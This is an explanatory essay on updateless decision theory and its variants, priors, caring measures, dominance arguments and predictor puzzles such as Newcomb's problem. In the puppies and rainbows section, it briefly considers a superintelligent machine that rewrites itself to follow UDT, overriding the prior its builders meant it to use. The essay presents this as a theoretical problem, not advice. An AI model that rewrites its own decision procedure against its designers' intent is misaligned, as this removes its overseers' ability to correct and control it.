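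The comparison stays the same even if the agent lives on Earth for decades without seeing a lizard. This is the No-mega problem on a larger scale. To learn what kind of world it is in, an agent needs a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange worlds, and any of these might reward odd behaviour on Earth. Some will reward opposite behaviours and cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them all to cancel exactly. Updateful agents can also have strange beliefs, such as that a god will punish them after death for eating apples, but they can at least ignore a world once they know they are not in it.

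In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski argues for UDT but counts the need for a prior as a drawback. UDT gives the best procedure for any single decision problem, but only if someone supplies the right prior for that problem. Causal and evidential decision theorists need only their current beliefs.

One remedy is to update the prior with a delay. Under what Demski calls *eventual learning*, the agent at time t follows UDT with the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f(t) is half of t, for example, the agent in week 10 uses its beliefs from week 5. It soon stops paying for Omega's old coin, because those beliefs come to include the result, and it eventually stops taking the lizards into account too. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, however, the agent keeps paying, because its delayed beliefs never include the latest toss.

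But this agent has a reason to rewrite itself, because before the single toss it would want to commit itself to paying forever. Demski therefore does not propose eventual learning as a requirement of rationality. He also considers keeping UDT but allowing only priors in which one world's rewards depend to a limited extent on what the agent does in another. An agent with such a prior can learn, but its prior is wrong if the real world contains a persistent Omega. Whether a prior can be rich enough for learning and still avoid lizards is an open problem.

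### Revising the prior without updating it

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) addresses a different defect. An agent may commit to a policy before it has thought of some relevant possibility. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan when it discovers the possibility. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of the possibility. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those consistent with what it has already done. It does not condition the new prior on what it has observed.

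Their example is a game of Chicken. Alice and a predictor each choose to dare or swerve, and the predictor moves first. A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy and swerves if she would dare even after seeing it dare. Otherwise, it dares. A crazy predictor always dares.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility if crazy has prior probability p |
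|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At first Alice has not thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to dare whatever happens. Then she sees the predictor dare, and the possibility occurs to her. If she decides she should have given it a prior probability of 1/2, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she decides on 1/20, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares and probably crashes. An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases, because once the predictor has dared, she gets −1 for swerving and −10 for daring. Open-minded Alice is still updateless, because what she has seen changes which possibilities she considers but not the prior probabilities she gives them.

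Alice's open-mindedness lets a normal predictor exploit her. If he knows that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, he can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer following the revised prior, because an agent that refuses to be exploited has to keep daring against crazy predictors.

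Macé and colleagues leave open how the agent should choose its new prior. A popular proposal is to assign the new possibility a probability and keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Critics have replied that a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revise a prior when reflection leads them to better principles for setting priors, but leave a full account of this to future work.

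Reflection is more relevant than new possibilities to the problems with UDT described above. An agent with a very broad prior has considered lizards from the start, and an agent that pays Omega every week never discovers a possibility it had missed. Either agent can change course only by deciding that its original weights were wrong. Demski thinks that people are in this position. Suppose we knew exactly what we wanted and could build a UDT machine to pursue it, but could not tell which of two priors was really ours. We would want the machine to find out and act on the answer rather than keep using an even mixture of the two forever. An agent that is unsure which prior it endorses has the same reason to find out.

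An agent must still decide what to be updateful about. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* now uses its title as a name for any attempt to let some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence. The most definite proposal so far relies on bargaining.

### Hypotheses as bargainers

The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and chooses the policy they would agree on if each were a party looking after its own interests. It calculates this agreement using the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, each measured against what that party would get without an agreement.

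Demski first tried this on a small version of the repeated mugging. The agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times, always about the same coin. The parties are the heads world and the tails world, and each gets $0 if they fail to agree.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
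| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. Under UDT, with equal weights and utility linear in money, it would pay all five times. The compromise depends on the fallback of $0. If the agent kept its $500 whenever the parties failed to agree, every payment would leave the tails world worse off than no agreement, so the parties would never agree to one.

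*Geometric UDT* needs a fallback for every problem. Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, proposes the policy π₀ that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

∏_i (E_i[U | π] − E_i[U | π₀]),

where E_i is the expected value under hypothesis i. It must consider only policies under which no hypothesis does worse than the fallback. Otherwise, as a reader noticed, two losses would multiply to a positive number and count as a success.

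Whether such an agent pays Omega depends on how it divides its prior. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying gains $4,950 over the updateful policy, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. In *Coherent Care*, Demski describes a scale between Geometric UDT with one hypothesis covering every world, which is the same as UDT, and Geometric UDT with a fine enough division, which is updateful. The agent therefore has to decide which differences between worlds require bargaining, and Demski suggests those that bear on what it might really care about.

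### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's main example, people build a superintelligent machine to serve human values. They have narrowed those values down to two possibilities, filling the universe with puppies or with rainbows, and give each a probability of 0.5. The machine will find out which is right within seconds. Rainbows are slightly easier to make, so success is worth 100 in the rainbow world and 90 in the puppy world. Making the wrong product is worth 0 in either world.

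If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, UDT causes no trouble. Always making rainbows is worth 50 on average, and always making puppies is worth 45. Learning which of the two people value and then making it is worth 95, so the machine does that.

But the hypotheses may be *nosy neighbours*, meaning that each values its puppies or rainbows in both worlds. For example, someone who cares about patterns in a mathematical system, no matter whether or where anyone runs it, already cares about more than the actual world. A simulation of the rainbow world inside the puppy world could have the same effect.

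| The machine's policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Puppies in the puppy world, rainbows in the rainbow world | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Rainbows in the puppy world, puppies in the rainbow world | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now fills both worlds with rainbows, since 100 is more than 95. If people turn out to value puppies, they get nothing, however clear the evidence about their values.

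Geometric UDT starts from the updateful policy, which makes whatever people value and scores 90 and 100 under the two hypotheses. Every extra puppy takes the place of a rainbow, so the machine cannot improve on this fallback for both hypotheses. It could also make the puppies in the rainbow world and the rainbows in the puppy world, because under hypotheses this nosy, it doesn't matter where things are.

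Bargaining can also improve on the fallback. Suppose that the puppy world could hold 45 units of puppies or 200 of rainbows, and the rainbow world 90 of puppies or 100 of rainbows. The updateful policy then gives the puppy hypothesis 45 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world gives them 90 and 200, and this policy has the largest product of gains over the fallback, 45 · 100 = 4,500. UDT would still make only rainbows, because that yields an average of 150, against 145 for the bargained policy.

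A complete class theorem shows that a Pareto-optimal policy is the best policy for some prior. Demski calls it the fair prior, as opposed to the agent's honest prior. In his example, the fair prior assigns puppies a probability of 10/19 instead of the honest prior's 1/2.

### Is all rainbows a mistake?

Slepnev replied to Demski that if under both hypotheses it does not matter which world is actual, the machine should make rainbows everywhere, because it has no reason to find out which world it is in and rainbows are easier to make. He suspected that this policy looks wrong because people do not have such preferences and instead want the machine to follow some good process for settling what they value. A machine built to do that would not use a prior to weigh puppies against rainbows.

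Demski agrees with Slepnev if the even odds describe what people want, half puppies and half rainbows. He disagrees if people have one true set of values and the odds express only their ignorance of it, because making only rainbows would then risk a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided. He adds that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. This is true when it is compared with the updateful policy, since Geometric UDT never does worse, but not when it is compared with UDT. If people value rainbows, UDT gives them 200 and Geometric UDT gives them 100. Geometric UDT offers a guarantee for each hypothesis but has a lower average than UDT.

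That loss also brings back the problem of self-modification. According to its honest prior, the machine would gain 5 by rewriting itself to follow UDT, so it has a reason to do so unless it judges the rewriting by the fair prior too.

The guarantee also doesn't deal with the original lizards, which reward updateful policies. The fallback is an updateful policy, so it already earns their reward. Paying Omega would help the Earth hypothesis but lose the reward under the lizard hypothesis, so Geometric UDT refuses to pay. The guarantee does protect the agent from lizards that want something else. If they demanded that the agent give away its savings on Earth, UDT might obey, but Geometric UDT never leaves the Earth hypothesis worse off than an updateful agent would.

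### Exact opposites

Geometric UDT fails when two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences. In the case where swapping worlds doubles the payoffs of the puppy and rainbow hypotheses, suppose there are two more hypotheses, one on which more statues are better and one on which fewer are better. If the swap doesn't change the number of statues, the gain on each statue hypothesis is 0, so the product of all four gains is 0. The product for the fallback is also 0, so the rule ranks the swap and the fallback equally, although the swap is better on two hypotheses and worse on none.

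The agent could leave out of the product any hypothesis that gains nothing. But if the swap changes the number of statues even slightly, it makes one of the two opposed hypotheses worse off, and the agent has to reject it. When the hypotheses are so varied that each has an exact opposite, every change that improves things for one makes another worse off, so the agent can never improve on the updateful policy. Demski expects this to be common with machine-learning methods, which tend to produce very broad sets of hypotheses. He suggests requiring Pareto optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the true human values, though someone would then have to decide which hypotheses to leave out.

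## Whether a prior remains under another name

In the puppies and rainbows example, Geometric UDT chooses as if it gave the puppy hypothesis a probability of 10/19, although no one specified that probability. The same can happen with other agents that do without a prior. If an agent ranks combined outcomes directly or guards against the worst case, an observer may still find probabilities under which its choices maximise expected utility. Whether the agent then has a prior depends on what we take probabilities to be, and we can learn little about that from its choices.

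### Trading probability for utility

A UDT agent ranks policies by the sum of P(w)·U(w, π) over all possible worlds. If we multiply P(w) by any positive function g(w) and divide U(w, π) by g(w), the two changes cancel in every term, so every policy keeps the same sum. The new weights may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total doesn't change the ranking.

This is the general form of the result, restated by Koch and colleagues, that choices reveal only the products of probability and utility. So before the toss, an agent that is 99% sure Omega's coin will land tails can place exactly the same value on paying as an agent that thinks the coin is fair, if the first agent values a dollar sufficiently more on heads than on tails.

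An agent's behaviour does not clearly reveal even a probability of zero. An agent that thinks a world is impossible ignores what would happen there, but so does an agent that thinks the world is likely and gives the same utility to everything that could happen in it.

In a recent essay, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi looks for a prize that is worth the same in every world, which would let us separate probability from utility. Money works for bets on rain but not for bets on hyperinflation. Suppose someone gives hyperinflation a probability of 10% and expects it to make a dollar worth a tenth as much. She is indifferent between receiving $1 if it doesn't happen and $90 if it does. Anyone who assumed that a dollar keeps its value would conclude that her probability is 1/91.

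Rewarding Sleeping Beauty with chocolate that she eats at once avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose that each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a new random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If eating and forgetting two chocolates is twice as good as eating and forgetting one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If all that matters is whether she eats any, she is indifferent when p is about 0.38. The "probability" of heads inferred from her choices therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

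Matolcsi's best candidate is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. But if the bet is about how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet may be worth less in a universe that is already full of them. If the bet is about whether we live in a simulation, it is unclear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation.

He also doubts that a formula can supply the probabilities. The best-known one, Solomonoff induction, gives more probability to worlds that a shorter computer program can generate. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived language "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is very short. The choice of language stops mattering with unlimited evidence, but it can still matter to someone about to open the door, who has only limited evidence.

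Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday questions. For stranger ones, he prefers to ask which action leads to a better world. One reader objected that he had criticized particular definitions of probability, not probability in general. Matolcsi admits that his approach is still missing something. Carrying an umbrella helps him in the worlds where it rains and inconveniences him in the others, so he needs some way to weigh the worlds against each other. Those weights will serve as a prior, whatever he calls them.

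### Weights as care

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai suggests what such weights could be if they are not beliefs. He first considers the usual view, that one possible world is real and probabilities express beliefs about which. Before observing anything, an agent has no basis for such beliefs, because it knows nothing about how that world became real. The same problem arises if all the worlds are real and the agent is guessing which one it is in, or if some worlds are somehow more real than others. In each case, the prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains information, such as the choice of programming language in Solomonoff induction. Evolved instincts can't supply a prior either, because we can trust them only if evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, which would itself have needed a prior.

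Dai leans towards the view that all possible worlds are real and that the weights on them measure how much an agent cares about each one. The weights are still arbitrary, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This is the best argument for the view, because it removes the need for a justification that no prior seems to have.

Garrabrant, who holds a similar view, points out that caring about a world is different from wanting it to be real. Someone who gives heads a probability of 90% cares nine times as much about the futures with heads as about the futures with tails. She doesn't hope for heads, but she would rather receive a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails. Garrabrant applies this reading only to uncertainty about which world one is in, and keeps ordinary probabilities for unproved mathematical statements.

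The obvious objection is that nobody's beliefs can then be wrong. One of Dai's readers complained that a creationist and an atheist would differ only in taste, and asked why he shouldn't adopt a prior on which everything turns out as he wishes. Dai replied that people don't care only about the worlds where they are lucky. If someone proved to you that every possible world is real, you probably wouldn't spend all your money on lottery tickets, because you also care about the worlds where you lose. This explains why few people are tempted by a wishful prior, but it gives no reason to criticise somebody who has one.

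Garrabrant answers the objection with a distinction from ethics. People want some things for their own sake and others as a means, and they can be wrong about whether the means will work. Similarly, he calls a belief *terminal* if it directly expresses how much a person cares about different worlds, and *instrumental* if she derives it from other beliefs. Suppose he has a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and you think it is fair. Your terminal belief is a form of Occam's razor, which leads you to expect coins to behave as they have before. But you have overlooked that he chose this coin for a thought experiment, so your instrumental belief that it is fair is wrong by your own standards.

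Under Garrabrant's distinction, most ordinary mistakes still count as mistakes. A man who gives even odds that Bigfoot is in the next room has made a mistake if those odds conflict with how he reasons about every other room. But if he cares equally about worlds with and without Bigfoot next door, his odds are not a mistake by this standard. One defender of the caring measure similarly accepted that someone who cares only about universes where God exists should act as if God exists, and is not objectively wrong to do so.

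An agent that uses a caring measure doesn't have to justify its weights by evidence, but it still has to choose them. A grower who can't say how probable a wet year is may be just as unable to say how much more she cares about wet years than dry ones.

### The complete class theorem

An agent that has never chosen a prior may still act as if it had one. The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Wald, gives conditions under which this must happen. In the version that Demski (2018) presents in *Complete Class*, there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, and the agent can randomise between policies. Each policy has an expected utility in each world. Every Pareto-optimal policy has the highest expected utility for some prior. Conversely, if a policy has the highest expected utility for a prior that gives every world a positive probability, then it is Pareto-optimal.

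Demski's example has two worlds and three policies, with utilities in the two worlds of (2, 2) for A, (1, 10) for B and (10, 1) for C. No policy is better than another in both worlds. If p is the probability of the first world, B has an expected utility of 10 − 9p and C has 1 + 9p. At least one of these is 5.5 or more whatever p is, while A always has 2, so A doesn't maximise expected utility under any prior. But if randomising is allowed, A is no longer Pareto-optimal, because tossing a fair coin between B and C gives expected utilities of (5.5, 5.5), which is better than A in both worlds.

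The proof generalises this by treating each policy as a point with one coordinate for each world. Randomising fills in the space between the points, so the available policies form a convex set. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, this set doesn't overlap the region of points that are better than it in every world. A flat surface, or a straight line if there are only two worlds, then separates the two, and its slope gives the worlds' relative weights. In Demski's example, the line from B to C gives each world a weight of 1/2.

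An agent that can't randomise may choose A, as maximin recommends, even though no prior makes A the best choice. If there are infinitely many actions, the prior may have to give some world probability zero. The commenter jessicata describes a forecaster who states a probability x for heads and loses (1 − x)² on heads and x² on tails. Always stating 0 is Pareto-optimal, because any other forecast loses more on tails, but it is best only for a forecaster who is certain of tails.

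The same mathematics applies to groups if we replace worlds with people. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when people agree on the probabilities, a Pareto-optimal policy for the group maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies a machine that serves people who disagree about the probabilities. Demski explains that the weights then follow Bayes' rule. If two people start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2, after rain the first has four times the weight of the second. In effect, they have bet their influence on their beliefs. The machine acts like a single agent that began with a prior over the two people, although neither of them held that prior.

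### Two offers

Suppose an agent has no idea which of two worlds is real. It is offered a bet that gains 10,000 in the first world and loses 100 in the second, and then a bet with the payoffs reversed. A maximin agent that judges each bet by itself refuses both, because it could lose 100 on either. No prior would lead an agent that maximizes expected value to refuse both, because refusing the first bet requires the first world to have a probability of at most 1/101, and refusing the second requires it to have a probability of at least 100/101.

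| Policy | First world | Second world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first offer | 10,000 | −100 | −100 |
| Accept only the second offer | −100 | 10,000 | −100 |
| Accept both | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

Refusing both is worse than accepting both in either world, so it isn't Pareto-optimal and the theorem does not apply to it. If the agent ranks all four policies before it answers, it will accept both under maximin, and also under every prior that gives the first world a probability between 1/101 and 100/101.

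By choosing a whole policy, the agent avoids the bad result and makes a choice that fits a prior, but which prior fits depends on the offers. Suppose the agent knows that it will receive a second copy of the first offer. Accepting all three offers would give it (19,900; 9,800), which has a worse worst case than 9,900, so it accepts one copy and refuses the other. This choice fits only a probability of 1/101 for the first world, at which the first offer is worth nothing. If the extra offer had been a copy of the second one, the only fitting probability would have been 100/101, whereas an agent with a prior would not change it merely because another bet was available.

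The agent also has to know which offers are coming. If the second might never arrive, accepting the first could leave the agent with a loss of 100, so an agent using maximin refuses. It then misses a certain gain of 9,900 if the second offer does arrive. Its policy is still Pareto-optimal, because it avoids a loss in the second world when no second offer comes. By the theorem, some prior fits this policy, but that prior has to give a probability of about 99% or more to being in the second world with no second offer.

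### Fitting a prior and having one

In a comment on Demski's post, jessicata objected that the theorem shows only that a prior can rationalise a Pareto-optimal choice, not that the agent used one to make it. Demski agreed. His fair prior for puppies and rainbows illustrates this objection. With a probability of 10/19 for puppies, always making puppies, always making rainbows, and making whichever people value are each worth about 94.7. The fair prior therefore gives the machine no reason to prefer the bargained policy, which it prefers because of the bargaining rule.

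Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that seeing which agents perform best gives very little guidance about which prior is right. If performing well means only avoiding policies that are worse in every world, a huge range of priors meets that standard. If it means doing well on average, we need to know how much weight to give each world, which the prior was supposed to supply.

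For example, we must decide how likely wet years are before we can tell whether a prior that leads the grower to plant barley performs better than one that leads her to plant rye. Past harvests help only if we assume that the future will resemble the past. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that are not about performance, such as Occam's razor, and that these may favour a credal set over a single prior.

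One could try to turn the credal set back into a prior by averaging its members. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy replies that averaging returns the agent to the Bayesian setting, and that it is unclear how to average a set with infinitely many dimensions. In Ellsberg's urns, for example, if the bettor averages probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 evenly, she gets 0.5 and no longer prefers the urn with known contents. DiGiovanni adds that an agent that could not weigh the evidence well enough to settle on one distribution will probably have the same trouble weighing the distributions.

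He also describes a sign that an agent really lacks a prior. Suppose the bettor prefers one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in her set. A $100 bet on black from the unknown urn is worth between $40 and $60 to her, so she can't rank it against a certain $50. She still can't if the certain sum rises to $51. With a prior of 0.5 on black, she would be indifferent at $50 and would take the $51.

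An agent with a credal set instead of a single prior must still choose something, and an observer can often fit a prior to her choices. In the discussion of *Winning isn't enough*, the reply was that this prior is "nothing more than a mathematical device" for describing behaviour. A reader answered that the agent might be asked to bet on any question, so she must fix her odds on every question in advance to avoid dominated policies. Those odds would have to lie within her credal set. If the reader is right, the agent regards the fitted prior as reasonable, but this doesn't show that she believes it more than the others in her set.

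An agent like this can also mishandle the two offers by refusing each one when it comes. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that it should also rule out plans that were dominated from its earlier point of view. The agent then has to stay committed to that point of view, as a UDT agent does, but the point of view can include many distributions.

### Starting from dominance

We can see that refusing both offers is a mistake without using a prior. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, builds a theory from judgements of this kind. The usual theory starts with an agent's preferences and constructs probabilities from them. Easwaran objects that these probabilities need not match what the agent believes. He instead starts with *dominance*, the rule that one act is better than another if its outcome is better in every state of the world. He then adds cases in which an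 agent ought to be indifferent between acts. If it ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it ought to prefer A to C.

In one of these cases, two acts trade off exactly. The states in which one act is better are together as probable as those in which the other is better, and the differences in value are the same. In the counterfactual mugging, for example, paying gives 10,000 on heads and −100 on tails. Compared with getting 4,950 either way, paying is better by 5,050 on heads and worse by 5,050 on tails. If heads and tails are equally probable, paying is therefore as good as getting 4,950 either way. That dominates getting 0 either way, as refusing does, so the agent should choose the policy of paying.

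This argument uses the judgement that heads and tails are equally probable, but not the number 0.5. Easwaran proves that if the agent has numerical probabilities and utilities, his rules produce all of expected utility theory's preferences between acts with finite expected values. With weaker assumptions, the rules rank fewer acts, but adding more rules never reverses an existing preference.

An agent can make some decisions using comparisons of probability instead of exact figures. Without even those, it has only dominance, which can't decide between paying Omega and refusing. In Newcomb's problem, dominance favors taking both boxes if the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", because taking both is better in each. Easwaran allows different acts to have different sets of states, so that his theory doesn't automatically recommend two-boxing, but he leaves the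 problem open.

### Facts that depend on the agent

Dominance arguments have trouble with Newcomb's problem because the contents of the box depend on what kind of agent is choosing. Garrabrant suspects that arguments from Pareto-optimality fail whenever an agent influences the facts it is uncertain about. In *Bayesian probability is for things that are space-like separated from you*, he says the standard justifications of Bayesian probability assume that believing something does not affect whether it is true. In physics, space-like separated events cannot influence each other.

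One of his readers thought this problem was common, since people who believe they are confident or attractive often come across that way. Imagine a speaker who will do well if she is certain of success and badly if she is certain of failure. Suppose she scores 1 for being certain of the truth and 0 for being certain of a falsehood. Certainty of success then scores 1 if she succeeds and 0 if she fails, and certainty of failure scores the reverse. Each belief makes itself true, so she will score 1 either way, even though the scores look like a trade-off that requires a prior. If she wants to do well, she should be certain of success, and she can work this out without knowing how probable success is.

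UDT counts everything the agent influences as part of the outcome and lets the possible worlds differ only in the rest. The theorem then applies to whole policies. A reader of Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 4* (2022) similarly suggests that an action in Savage's theorem may have to be a policy in cases like the absent-minded driver. UDT's approach works for the counterfactual mugging, where the coin's fall doesn't depend on the agent. But it requires the agent to know which facts depend on it, and the agent may not know this when the facts are mathematical ones about its own reasoning.

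Slepnev's utility-only version of UDT may still contain a prior under another name. As Demski told him, people defend such theories with Pareto arguments too, whether they speak of probabilities, a caring measure or utility alone.

### Choices that work against each other

In his later defence of UDT, Demski asks what it means to put an agent into a decision problem. Philosophers usually describe what an agent believes and what actions it can take, then ask what it should do. Demski instead treats a problem as a process that consults the agent's decision rule, perhaps several times and in imaginary situations, and then returns a utility. We can then check whether the problem is *calibrated* for the agent, meaning that the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when that agent is in it.

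The Smoking Lesion, a standard test of decision theories, fails this check for causal decision theorists. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Causal decision theorists all smoke, so among them smoking isn't evidence of the lesion, and they can't correctly believe that the published correlation applies to people like them. The transparent Newcomb problem passes, because a predictor can work out what any decision rule would do on seeing a full box.

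Demski's claim that UDT gives the best procedure for any single problem applies to calibrated problems if we allow questions about imaginary situations and judge rules by their average utility. A stricter requirement is that the agent's beliefs be true whenever anyone consults its rule, so that an agent imagined by a predictor knows it may be imaginary. This favours updateful theories. Demski prefers the weaker requirement because it seems to cover more problems, though he can imagine deciding that the two are equivalent.

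Clifton and DiGiovanni's objection applies here because UDT maximises an average that uses the problem's own probabilities. Demski acknowledges these probabilities and says they are subjective too, since someone imagined the problem.

Demski's other argument relies less on averages. He points out that the parts of an animal usually serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. A single agent's decisions should also serve common purposes and not undermine each other. Under one test he considers, an agent fails if some change would be better from the standpoint of every decision. The maximin agent that judges the two offers separately fails this test, because its refusals together cost it 9,900 whichever world is real.

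An agent that passes the test doesn't have to have one fixed set of beliefs. If it wants money only in the real world, it may treat how Omega's coin lands as part of what determines its values, as Geometric UDT can. It can then refuse to pay on tails without working against itself. Demski has not worked out this idea in detail.

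## Predictors that target the agent's reasoning, and bets on mathematical facts

An agent can choose its policy for a coin toss before the coin is tossed. It is harder to say when an agent should choose its policy for facts it can calculate, such as what a predictor expects or whether a digit of π is even. If it calculates the fact first, it may act on the result and do worse than an agent that never made the calculation.

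### An agent that can predict its predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem that the computer scientist Gary Drescher devised, is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can run the predictor's program and find out whether the million is in the opaque box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes gets it an extra $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but she can reason about it and foresee that the agent will calculate her prediction, treat it as settled and take both boxes. She leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that could not run her program might have taken one box and got the million.

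In a discussion of Slepnev's *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Nesov objected that such a predictor might as well be a rock, because her prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision and the problem merely stipulates that she predicts two-boxing. Dai answered thirteen years later that the predictor does respond to the agent, since she predicts two-boxing because the agent updates on what it has calculated. Drescher had already pointed out that the prediction is independent of the decision only in UDT's sense of dependence, and that UDT's use of this sense doesn't show that the sense is the right one.

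*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents a formal model that originated with Slepnev. Both players search for proofs, one in PA and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The predictor fills the opaque box only if she proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

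Suppose that the agent uses ZFC with a limit on the length of proofs, and the predictor uses PA without a limit.

1. The agent's search must end, so PA can record every step of it and prove which action the agent takes.
2. ZFC can prove this about PA, and also that PA proves nothing false. It therefore proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, which is when the predictor fills the box.
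3. The agent finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, it finds no proof of $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets the million.

Suppose the predictor searches for proofs in ZFC up to a length limit, and the agent searches in PA without a limit. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can prove in PA whether the box is full. It can then prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the box is full, or $1,000 if it is empty. Either way, this is the best result it can prove, so it takes both boxes. ZFC has a short proof that the agent will do this, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* derives the same failure for an agent and a predictor with halting oracles.

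PA can prove that the box is empty, so it also proves that taking only that box would yield $0. The losing agent therefore never considers that the box might have been full if the agent had been disposed to take only that box. This counts against defending the agent on the grounds that PA can't prove ZFC consistent and so gives the agent no proof that the predictor is reliable.

### What ignoring the calculation would require

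A reader suggested that the agent could simply decline to run the predictor's program. Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that would do so by itself, and that existing versions of UDT had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". The agent may be able to prove that acting on long proofs leaves it with $1,000, but its rule is to take the action with the best proven result, with no exception for proofs that would lose it money if used.

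An agent might reason that if it keeps calculating, the predictor will no longer be able to follow it, so it should stop and take one box now. It would have to reach this conclusion while its search was still short enough for the predictor to follow, but already long enough to show that her predictions were sound. The version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it unlikely that such a moment exists. An agent that uses logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved statements, has a better chance of finding one.

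Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses this. His agent chooses a policy using the beliefs it has early in its calculations, then uses its later beliefs to carry the policy out. An agent that can calculate for n steps might choose its policy after log n of them. If the predictor can calculate for longer than that, she can work out which policy the agent has chosen. When it chooses, the agent does not yet know her prediction, but it can see that she will respond to its policy, so it chooses to take one box. If she fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent does slightly better by randomly taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, which earns it about $1,000,050 on average.

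Demski calls the method a "dirty trick". The agent has to choose late enough to have sensible beliefs and early enough not to know the prediction, and Demski has no principle for finding that time. His results also concern only what happens as n grows without limit. Martín Soto, who commented on the post, argued that the difficulty has no general solution, because an agent could be sure of choosing at the right time only if it already knew exactly what information it would be better off without.

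The method also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if and only if the agent crosses as one of the random experiments it uses to test its policies. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields 0, it would cross only as an experiment, and crossing would yield 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields 0, so it stays. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only postpones the failure, because as n grows, even the early stage becomes long enough to include the proof. Demski only sketches this argument, and Paul Christiano, another researcher, doubted that it works.

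Keeping a fixed prior over coins and other physical facts does not help an agent in Agent Simulates Predictor. As Dai says, UDT 1.1 still updates on what it calculates. A utility-only agent takes one box if its list of outcomes treats the prediction as dependent on its policy, but Nesov disputed that dependence. A plain maximin agent takes both boxes whether or not it has calculated the prediction. With the Nirvana trick, an infra-Bayesian agent takes one box as in Newcomb's original problem, but the trick does not settle what happens once the agent has calculated the prediction.

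### A reward for taking both boxes

The name "anti-Newcomb problem" refers to two different puzzles. In the simpler one, Omega gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone else. Suppose an agent may face either this puzzle or Newcomb's problem, and the predictions are always right.

| Policy for Newcomb's problem | Result in Newcomb's problem | Result in the anti-Newcomb problem |
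|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the agent meets Newcomb's problem with probability p and the other problem with probability 1 − p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000p + 1,000,000(1 − p). One-boxing is better only if p is above 1,000/1,999, or just over one half. A UDT agent's choice therefore depends on its prior over the problems it might meet, as it does with No-mega, the predictor who rewards agents for refusing Omega.

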